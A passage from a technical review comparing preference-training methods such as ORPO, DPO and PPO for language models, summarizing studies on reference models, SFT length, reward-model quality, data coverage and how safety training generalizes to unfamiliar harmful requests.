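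They tested the idea on very small neural networks, with one to eight hidden units, that learned to rank pairs of numbers. For half of the prompts, they raised both responses' scores by the same amount, which left the correct ranking unchanged. All the losses gave equally accurate rankings without this shift, but with it the results depended on network size. With one hidden unit, the methods' error ranges overlapped; with three, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate; and with more than four, all the methods did well. On this account, the choice of loss matters most when the task is moderately difficult, so that the model can learn it but has no spare capacity.

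The team matches the three cases to the Llama experiments. The 3B model on UltraFeedback has too little capacity, the 8B model is in the middle, and summarization is easy enough for the 3B model that nearly every method wins over 90% of comparisons (ORPO 90.2%, DPO 91.2%). But they made this match after seeing the results, and in an earlier version of their paper they instead explained the results by saying that small models cannot make full use of a pairwise signal. A measurement on the Llama models partly supports the newer explanation. At 8B, scores varied more from prompt to prompt under pairwise losses, as expected, but the two 3B experiments gave mixed results.

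The finding is better supported than the explanation. In the maths tests, the team tried two more ways of scoring responses, each with both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version did better both times with the 14B model, by 2.4 and 0.9 points, but the differences were much smaller with the 7B model. Cal-DPO's loss contains a pairwise term as well as pointwise ones, so the division into two groups is not exact.

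### What the reference model adds

Among the pairwise methods, those without a reference model did about as well as those with one. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, rewrite DPO's loss in a way that helps to explain this:

−log sigmoid( β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) − m )

where m = β log ref(y_w | x) − β log ref(y_l | x)

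DPO uses the reference model only to set m, the margin by which the policy must favour the chosen response. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, and ORPO uses none. DPO's margin differs from pair to pair, but it comes from a model that has not learned the preferences. If the SFT model favours the rejected response, m is negative and DPO requires less of the policy on that pair.

Other teams have also found that dropping the reference model lowers scores only slightly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a search over data size, learning rate and margin for SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. The best SimPO model averaged 62.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for DPO and 57.2 before preference training.

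The reference model may still make training less sensitive to settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with one were generally more stable, although their peak scores were no higher. But DPO, which uses one, can also be sensitive to β. When Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with different values of β, DPO did fairly well on MT-Bench at 0.01 but much worse at the other values, sometimes worse than the SFT model. The training curves looked similar for all values, so they gave little indication of these differences.

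This sensitivity makes comparisons with fixed settings hard to interpret. Li used a β of 0.1 for all methods and ranked 20 of them on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. ORPO came first with 53.9%, against 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO came last with 38.2%. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' maths experiments, SimPO worked best with a β of 20, so Li's setting may have been too low for it. That can't be the full explanation, because SimPO was the best of the five methods Li tested at 7 billion parameters with the same β.

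### How much SFT is enough

Two-stage ORPO is less simple than the original method, but the SFT stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 dialogues, then applied each preference method. With 5 to 10% of the dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000, most methods reached at least 95% of their score using the full dataset. Increasing the share from 3% to 5% more than doubled the AlpacaEval score.

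That jump may be due more to the number of updates than to the amount of data. The team used batches of 128 dialogues, so training on 3% of UltraChat took only about 49 updates and training on 5% took 81. Several passes through a smaller set might have worked just as well. The team also started some runs from the pretrained model without SFT, and these never matched the models that had the full SFT stage. But for ORPO, those runs used only the preference term, at a twentieth of the learning rate that had suited one-stage ORPO, so they are weak evidence about ORPO as Hong and colleagues designed it.

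The SFT stage's settings matter as well as its length. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering only the SFT learning rate improved later SimPO results by about 5 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 6 for Mistral. These gains are several times larger than the differences among the tuned pairwise methods.

On narrow tasks, a separate SFT stage may be unnecessary. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models to detect whether two sentences are paraphrases. DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy, SFT alone 89.9%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. In such a task, the chosen response is the correct label, so preference pairs give the model almost the same information as SFT examples.

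The SFT term can also be useful in its own right. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and ORPO on filling gaps in code, where the model has to stop exactly at the end of the gap. ORPO matched SFT to within one percentage point of exact matches, while DPO collapsed on the same pairs. The suggested reason is that DPO can favour almost any text that differs from the rejected response, including text that runs past the gap, while SFT trains directly on short, correct endings. In Li's maths test, SFT alone scored 54.4%, which was also about the same as ORPO. ORPO's SFT term seems to protect the model on such tasks, but these results give little sign that the model learned anything from the rejected responses.

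For general chat, then, ORPO lost little by dropping the reference model but a lot by merging SFT with preference training. The evidence for the second point is narrower, because the direct test of one stage against two used only one model and dataset. The study also didn't test RLHF. To isolate the effect of the loss, Gorbatovski and colleagues used only fixed sets of preference pairs, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Their near-tie between ORPO and DPO therefore doesn't show whether PPO would have produced a better model than either.

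## What a well-tuned PPO gains over training on fixed pairs

The main studies of how much a carefully tuned PPO gains over direct training compare PPO with DPO, not ORPO, so their results apply to ORPO only by inference. That inference is often reasonable, because DPO and ORPO scored about the same when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both. But some of the arguments change for ORPO because of its SFT term.

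### Three settings that decided PPO's results

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) investigated why DPO models led the academic benchmarks when companies had used PPO for their most successful chatbots. To test whether academic PPO runs were simply badly configured, they added three changes, one at a time, to an ordinary implementation with batches of 64 responses.

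Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards. Larger batches make each update less noisy. The last change replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's parameters, which slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the starting model.

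| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The dialogue column shows scores for Llama-2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, as rated by a public reward model that was not used in training. APPS and CodeContest are collections of programming problems. Code Llama 34B had 5 attempts at each APPS problem and 1,000 at each CodeContest problem.

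On the introductory APPS problems, the unmodified PPO solved fewer than half as many as the SFT model it started from. That result alone would suggest that PPO does harm. On dialogue, however, the three changes hardly mattered, so their absence is unlikely to have held PPO back in the OPT experiment by Hong and colleagues, who also trained on chat data. The small reward model, the strong KL penalty and the discount factor are more likely causes.

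### Dialogue, safety and code

With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on dialogue, but not by much. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. Much of the difference came from the fixed dataset. When Xu and colleagues ran DPO in rounds, with a reward model labelling new responses from the latest policy, its dialogue score rose from 0.611 to 0.678, closing more than half the gap to PPO's 0.718.

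The gap was wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. To combine the labels, the team marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama-2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored the results with SafeRLHF's evaluation models. The table gives the share of safe answers and the helpfulness relative to Beaver, the chat model released with SafeRLHF.

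| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

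Only PPO produced a model that was both safe and helpful. But the paper's benchmark comparison overstates PPO's lead in helpfulness, because it uses the DPO model with 95.8% safe answers, whose training data contained no pairs of two safe responses. Under the labelling rule, those were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided the label, so this model could hardly have learned to be helpful from the rest. The DPO model trained with those pairs was more helpful than the plain PPO model, but nearly one in five of its answers was unsafe.

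The programming results look the most dramatic. On CodeContest, the team drew 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted up to ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems this way, and PPO solved 22.4%. AlphaCode, an earlier and larger DeepMind system, solved 16.4%. DPO in rounds solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none because it wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data.

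These figures are weak evidence about RLHF with a learned reward model, because PPO's reward here came from running the programs on test cases. They show what PPO can do when the reward is almost perfect. DPO in rounds used the same test cases to label its pairs and still scored below SFT on APPS at every model size, so label quality does not explain its failure. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO beat SFT only at 13B and 34B. At 7B it solved 29.4% of them, against 30.0% for SFT.

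### Identical data at 13 billion parameters

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison, with less dramatic results, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used each method to train Tülu 2 13B, a Llama-2 model that had already been through SFT, on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on exactly the same pairs as DPO, and PPO used the same prompts. The table shows averages over the five datasets, with 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories.

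| Category | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | −2.5 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its lead was most consistent in coding, where it was ahead on every dataset, mostly because DPO made the model worse at coding than it had been after SFT. PPO made it slightly better. PPO models were also far more likely to work through maths and reasoning problems step by step, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

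The safety figure, by contrast, depends on a single dataset, made up of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes made the model less safe with either method, but the safety score fell to 67.3 with DPO and only to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on average. DPO led in truthfulness on four of the five datasets, but its lead comes mainly from Nectar, a large set of AI-ranked answers, where DPO scored 68.1 and PPO 60.1. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO was ahead in truthfulness too.

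The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on 14 datasets, with average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0. They reported that good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored 61.0, while PPO trained on any of the other four datasets used with it scored at most 58.7. Someone with a poor dataset would gain more by replacing it than by switching from DPO to PPO.

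A better reward model widened PPO's lead only a little. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of several answers from the SFT model raised the average score by 10.3 points, against 5.8 with a 13-billion-parameter one. After PPO training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points (62.8 against 62.2), although the larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. Training the 13B reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse. These tests can be run before PPO training, but they predicted the quality of the final policy poorly.

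### Responses missing from the data

DPO and RLHF share the same best policy under ideal conditions, so the gap between them needs explaining. Xu and colleagues attribute it to responses that appear in no preference pair. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimizes DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize DPO's loss.

The proof that PPO's solutions are among DPO's reuses the derivation of DPO. If a policy is optimal for the reward model that best fits the pairs, its DPO loss equals that reward model's loss, which is the lowest possible.

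A three-response example, which Liu and colleagues later adapted, shows that DPO also allows solutions that PPO rules out. In the original version, the third response appears in no pair, and the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero. A policy that writes this response 90% of the time can still minimize DPO's loss, but PPO's best policy never writes it.

The example depends on that probability being exactly zero. Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, and any policy that does so is optimal for some set of rewards. If the reward model can represent any scores, the two sets of solutions are the same and the theorem no longer distinguishes the methods.

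Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make a more robust argument in *The Importance of Online Data* by assuming that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. Trainers often enforce such limits by clipping or rescaling the scores. In the formula for the best policy, exp(r/β) is then at most e^(R/β), and its divisor, the sum Z, is at least e^(−R/β). RLHF can therefore raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(2R/β). With R at 1 and β at 0.5, the factor is about 55, so a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples will appear at most about 55 times in a million. DPO has no such limit for responses outside its pairs.

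From this they derive how well a dataset must cover the possible responses. Suppose the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. Coverage is then measured by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for any response and the reference model's, which they call C. A large C means that the policy often writes things the data rarely contain. The amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best one is then, up to a constant factor, at most

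C × √(average squared error of the learned reward on responses like those in the data)

For DPO, C has to cover every possible policy, because nothing keeps training near the reference model. For RLHF, C has to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller. Without full coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Its implicit reward can be almost right for every response in the data, but if the policy gives those responses slightly too little probability, the remainder can go to a response the reference model would never write.

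How much this protects RLHF in practice depends heavily on β. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, scores between −1 and 1 would allow a factor of e^100, which is effectively no limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still permit very large ratios.

They also tested the idea with a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on fixed pairs with DPO's loss but computes a KL penalty on responses the policy has just written. It needs no reward model and no new labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the policies stayed closer to the reference model. But the win rates were below PPO's in earlier work with a similar setup, so staying close to the reference model cannot be PPO's only advantage.

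Online training can also improve coverage, whereas a fixed dataset contains the same responses however often one trains on it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in rounds and argues that once the first batch of preferences has made the policy somewhat better, the next batch contains more good responses to compare.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

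Why online training with a reward model helps is a further puzzle, because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and the responses it scores during training add no new human judgements. Using a reward model can therefore lose information but cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

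They then showed that the two routes give different results in practice. For a fair comparison, they used DPO's loss for both versions, with Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The settings and the number of training steps were the same. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about as wide with less preference data.

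Experiments ruled out several common explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if extra samples worked merely by making the optimization easier. The online and offline versions had the same pull towards the reference model, so a stronger pull cannot be the cause. Even when every summary in the pairs came from the SFT model, a round of online training improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, so the gain does not depend on giving the reward model a more varied dataset.

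An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy whose token probabilities served as the score. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and that networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that simple rule, whereas DPO has to find the right policy among all possible ones. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

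If their explanation is right, the gap should vanish where judging an output is as hard as writing one. They tested this on two such tasks. When summaries were only two words long, online training gained at most about 1 point. When the reward was based on how many words a summary shared, in order, with one particular human-written summary, online training gained nothing, as predicted.

Both results have other possible explanations, though. The coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer of them than full ones and a fixed dataset covers them better. In the word-matching task, the reward model had to score matches with a human summary it had never seen, so it was probably just inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would not help under any theory. The experiments rule out several other explanations but do not separate this explanation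 from coverage.

### When direct training wins

If RLHF's advantage comes from a good reward model, it should disappear when the reward model is bad. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mathematically, assuming unlimited data. It divides the problem into cases according to whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the best possible policy.

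| | Reward model flexible enough | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy flexible enough** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy too limited** | RLHF at least as good | depends on which learns the better reward |

When the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO has no separate reward model, and the policy that best fits the preference pairs may be worse. When the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, RLHF optimizes an inaccurate reward, while DPO avoids that error by learning directly from the preferences. If both models are limited to the same degree, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

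Shi and colleagues think that in practice the policy's task is harder than the reward model's. A reward model scores a finished response, while DPO's policy has to encode the same judgement in its token probabilities, so each probability has to reflect how good the possible continuations are.

With limited data, this difference means DPO needs more examples. Suppose a response has d features, of which only k affect people's preferences. In a simplified task with two-token responses, the reward model's error can provably shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of pairs, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constant factors. This is the best case for the reward model, because it assumes the training procedure is given the number of features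 that matter. A procedure that is practical to compute has a slower guaranteed rate.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as a stand-in for the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but online DPO won when they instead froze most of the reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit one as data became scarce. The models are small and old, but the results go in the predicted direction.

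This would also explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, since Shi and colleagues consider that experiment's reward model weak. A weak reward model may also explain PPO's result in the OPT experiment with ORPO, where the reward model was smaller than the largest policy. However, size alone is a poor guide to a reward model's quality, since small ones performed well at evaluating summaries.

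### Which of these arguments apply to ORPO

ORPO does not fail in Xu and colleagues' three-response case, because its SFT term penalizes any probability that the policy gives to the unseen response. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods trained on contrasts between responses share DPO's weakness. ORPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists among the offline methods, is an exception in at least this case.

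The same term limits what ORPO can gain. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the data contain only the comparison "B beats A", both terms of ORPO's loss reach their minimum when the policy always writes B. PPO can do better if its reward model has learned from other prompts what makes a response good and correctly gives C a score of 2. With β at 1, PPO's best policy then writes C 53% of the time.

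But the pair contains no information about C, so the reward model could just as easily be wrong. Suppose it still scores C at 2, but C is a harmful answer whose true reward is −2. The last two columns show the average true reward in each case.

| Policy | A | B | C | C is worth 2 | C is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| ORPO at its minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
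| PPO, reward model gives C a 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | −0.77 |

With the accurate reward model, PPO beats ORPO by 0.35. With the wrong one, it loses by 1.77 and ends up worse than the model it started from. In this example, PPO does better on average only if the reward model is right about responses like C more than about 83% of the time. That threshold would change with other rewards or another β, but ORPO's result would not, because ORPO never tries C.

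Real policies are less rigid than this because they can generalize from one response to another. Song and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The preference pairs covered only half of the responses, and the best response was in the other half. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made this unseen response more likely and the chosen responses in the data less likely. In another simulation, the responses had no features in common, so the policy couldn't generalize between them, and DPO shifted probability to unseen responses regardless of their quality.

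These simulations did not include ORPO. Its SFT term opposes any fall in the probability of the chosen responses, so ORPO would probably shift less probability to unseen responses, good or bad.

The argument about judging and writing applies more directly to ORPO, whose preference term also uses the policy's own token probabilities as scores. Swamy and colleagues tested something similar, a policy trained without a reference model to rank responses by their total log-probability. It predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward but worse than an ordinary reward model. ORPO differs in that it averages over tokens, converts to odds and adds the SFT loss, but the result still suggests that removing the reference model does not make up for the lack of a separate reward model.

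Training in rounds brought DPO closer to PPO on dialogue, but there is little evidence on whether it would help ORPO. *ORPO-Distill* used ORPO to train two small models, with 1.1 and 1.8 billion parameters, on answers to multiple-choice and maths questions. The chosen responses were correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and the rejected ones were wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions came from the 1.8B model itself instead of the teacher, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3% on medical questions and from 45.9% to 56.5% on school science.

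Replacing the wrong solutions after every pass through the data lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks, even though the new ones reflected the model's current mistakes.

| Training | 1.1B model | 1.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 37.6% | 48.7% |
| ORPO, wrong solutions from the initial model | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| ORPO, wrong solutions from the latest model | 39.0% | 50.5% |
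| ORPO, half from each | 43.2% | 55.8% |

The suggested reason is that the latest model's mistakes are less varied and closer to correct reasoning, which leaves less contrast to learn from. *AIR* (2025) found a similar order for DPO with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on pairs with one response from the model itself and one from another model scored 1.4 points higher than training on pairs only from other models, and 2.6 points higher than training on pairs only from the model itself.

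Neither result contradicts the gains from online training with a reward model. *AIR* varied the source of the responses but did not collect new ones as the policy changed. *ORPO-Distill* did, but used them only as rejected responses, so the small model never learned from its own best answers. An online ORPO closer to PPO would take both responses from the current policy and have a judge pick the chosen one. The SFT term would then reinforce the policy's own best answers, which could improve from round to round instead of staying at the quality of the original dataset. But this would require a reward model or some other judge throughout training, which ORPO was designed to avoid.

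## Safety and unfamiliar prompts: two studies that trained both methods

People often send a finished model prompts that differ from those in its training data. Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *TPO* that DPO implicitly assumes its training preferences match those in deployment. They can differ in the mix of groups in the data, the prompts or the preferences themselves. ORPO makes the same assumption, and so does RLHF when it trains its reward model.

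A mismatch is especially serious in safety training. A model that refuses to write malware but explains how to injure someone has only learned to recognize one kind of request. If the safety tests resemble the training data, its developers may not notice the problem.

Two studies trained models with ORPO and PPO on the same preferences and tested them on unfamiliar prompts. PPO was far safer than ORPO in one study, but hardly safer than a model with no safety training in the other.

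### Four methods from one starting model

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started from Meta's original LLaMA-7B after SFT on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. From this checkpoint they trained one model each with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs, and it keeps a reference model, as DPO does.

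All four methods and PPO's reward model used the same mixture of 9,686 examples from AlpacaFarm and 10,796 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful requests with labelled responses. The team kept only those PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that had one safe and one unsafe response, so the chosen response was always the safe one. The team also used the reward model without training the policy further, by having the SFT model write 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

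The familiar test prompts came from the same two datasets. For unfamiliar harmful requests, the team used 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it better, equal or worse on several criteria, including whether it gave harmful help. The same model had written the reference answers for BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, which people then reviewed and corrected.

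To check the judge, three annotators applied the same criteria to 1,920 answers. They agreed with it 98.4% of the time on harmful answers, 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness. But the answers came from four models much stronger than the study's LLaMA-7B models. If those stronger models refused nearly every harmful request, even an unreliable judge would have agreed with the annotators. A second check is more relevant because it used answers from the study's own SFT and DPO models. GPT-4o-mini judged these answers and agreed with the Llama judge on safety at least 97.5% of the time.

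### How often the models answered harmful requests

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most likely tokens.

| Training | Familiar (PKU-SafeRLHF) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
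| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

On familiar requests, ORPO and PPO are only 1.3 points apart, so a developer who tested only on those would have considered the two models about equally safe. But on DataAdvisor, the ORPO model answered 501 of 1,000 harmful requests and the PPO model answered 4. The choice of prompts can explain at most a few points of this gap, which was nearly as wide at a temperature of 1.0 (45.8% against 2.0%).

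Much of ORPO's rise from 7.4% to 50.1% comes from differences between the tests, so the rise overstates how badly ORPO generalizes. The SFT model had seen no safety data, so all three sets were equally new to it as safety tests, yet its rate also rose, from 17.4% to 91.4%. Evidently, either the DataAdvisor requests are harder for a model without safety training to refuse, or the judge was stricter on them.

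A fairer measure is the share of the SFT model's harmful answers that each method removed. ORPO removed 57% on the familiar requests, 33% on BeaverTails and 45% on DataAdvisor. PPO removed 65%, 69% and nearly 100%, and DPO removed 89%, 78% and 97%. By this measure ORPO still did worse on unfamiliar requests, but the drop is much smaller, and it was already well behind DPO on the familiar ones.

### False refusals, accuracy, length and variety

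A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing almost everything, so Janiak and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests. The next table shows the results on AlpacaEval prompts, which were also unfamiliar to the models. "As accurate" and "as concise" mean that the judge rated the answer at least as good as the reference. All columns except the last are for a temperature of 0.1. The diversity score compares 16 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.0, averaging three measures of how much their wording and meaning differ.

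| Training | False refusals | As accurate | As concise | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.2% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 0.536 |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 0.559 |
| KTO | 0.8% | 65.8% | 37.8% | 0.500 |
| PPO | 0.9% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 0.536 |
| DPO | 2.2% | 63.4% | 31.7% | 0.522 |

False refusals were rare for every method, so PPO and DPO did not become safe by refusing everything, although PPO's rate rose to 5.2% at a temperature of 1.0. These prompts are mostly ordinary instructions, so a model could pass this test and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The measure also depends on the judge. GPT-4o's labels for false refusals matched Llama's about 99% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini's matched only about half the time.

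ORPO's answers were 5.3 points more accurate than PPO's here. It also led by 4.1 points on familiar instructions and by 2.6 on a harder set, so its safety results do not come from a training run that failed altogether.

DPO was much less concise than ORPO or PPO. Its long answers helped it on proactivity, which Janiak and colleagues define as whether a reply to a harmful request explains the dangers or suggests a safe alternative. DPO matched the reference on this measure in 56% of cases on both unfamiliar sets, compared with 43% and 22% for PPO and 22% and 11% for ORPO. PPO had the best balance between helpful refusals and short answers.

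The differences in diversity are small, and ORPO has the highest score. Using a measure that compares the meaning of answers, the paper concludes that every method except ORPO made answers less varied than SFT did. However, PPO scored slightly above SFT on that measure, both on AlpacaEval (0.302 against 0.288) and on familiar instructions.

### What could explain ORPO's safety results

Like ORPO, DPO has no reward model, yet it was the safest method on two of the three sets. The lack of a reward model therefore cannot explain why ORPO did so much worse than PPO.

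A reward model was not enough by itself. When it selected the best of 16 SFT answers to each DataAdvisor request, 73.9% of the selected answers were harmful. PPO used the same reward model to change what the policy writes, and got the rate down to 2.0%. At a temperature of 1.0, the SFT model gave harmful answers to 91.3% of the requests. If its 16 answers to each request had been independent, all 16 would have been harmful for only about 23% of the requests, and a perfect reward model would have found a safe answer for the rest. Either the SFT model gave a harmful answer to the same requests nearly every time, or the reward model often preferred the harmful answers.

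Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO's SFT term is the cause, which is plausible. They gave the preference term a weight λ of 0.5 (which they list as β). At that weight, with the probabilities from the earlier worked example, ORPO pushes the chosen response up about 4.4 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, while DPO pushes both equally. ORPO therefore learns mostly by imitating safe answers, which may teach a model how to respond to requests like those in the data without teaching it what to avoid elsewhere.

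But the chosen answers to harmful requests were all safe, so the SFT term also trained the model for safety. SFT on safe responses had made Xu and colleagues' DPO model safer. If the SFT term did cause the problem, it probably dominated the updates, so the model learned too little from the rejected responses. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Janiak and colleagues wrote that they saw no safety benefit from ORPO's SFT component. Yet the ORPO model answered far fewer harmful requests than the SFT model it started from, and the experiment did not separate the effects of ORPO's two terms.

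KTO's results also weaken the suspicion, because they show that a method can generalize poorly without an SFT term. KTO has no such term, keeps a reference model and used the same learning rate as DPO, but it still answered 37.1% of the DataAdvisor requests. The methods also ranked differently when the team repeated the experiment, without PPO, on Qwen2, a newer model from Alibaba. At a temperature of 1.0, these models answered the following percentages of harmful requests.

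| Training (Qwen2) | Familiar | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| DPO | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| KTO | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

ORPO came last again, and KTO was now by far the safest. DPO did much worse on DataAdvisor with Qwen2 than with LLaMA, at 42.1% compared with 2.4%, both at a temperature of 1.0. The DPO loss alone therefore doesn't explain why DPO generalized so well on LLaMA-7B.

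The setup may also have put ORPO at a disadvantage. The team started it from the SFT checkpoint and kept the complete loss, a combination that also did poorly in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments. ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's, and all the methods made five passes through the data, so ORPO may have overfitted to the familiar prompts. The team reports tuning only PPO. They adjusted its KL penalty because false refusals rose steeply when the policy moved too far from the reference model.

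The SFT baseline is also a problem, since its training contained no safety data and so it doesn't show what SFT can do for safety. The missing control is a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses from the same mixture. If that model had also answered about half of the DataAdvisor requests, ORPO's preference term would have added nothing. An ORPO model trained without the SFT term would also have tested the suspicion. The lack of a reference model may also have contributed, since ORPO was the only one of the four methods without one.

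### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested the same four methods and GRPO on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each model on preferences from one domain (the source) and tested it on another (the target), in three tasks:

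- summaries, from informal Reddit posts to news articles
- answers to questions, from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks
- safety, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm

For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with one written by a person. On the forum questions, it agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human ones after SFT and then preference training, both on Reddit data.

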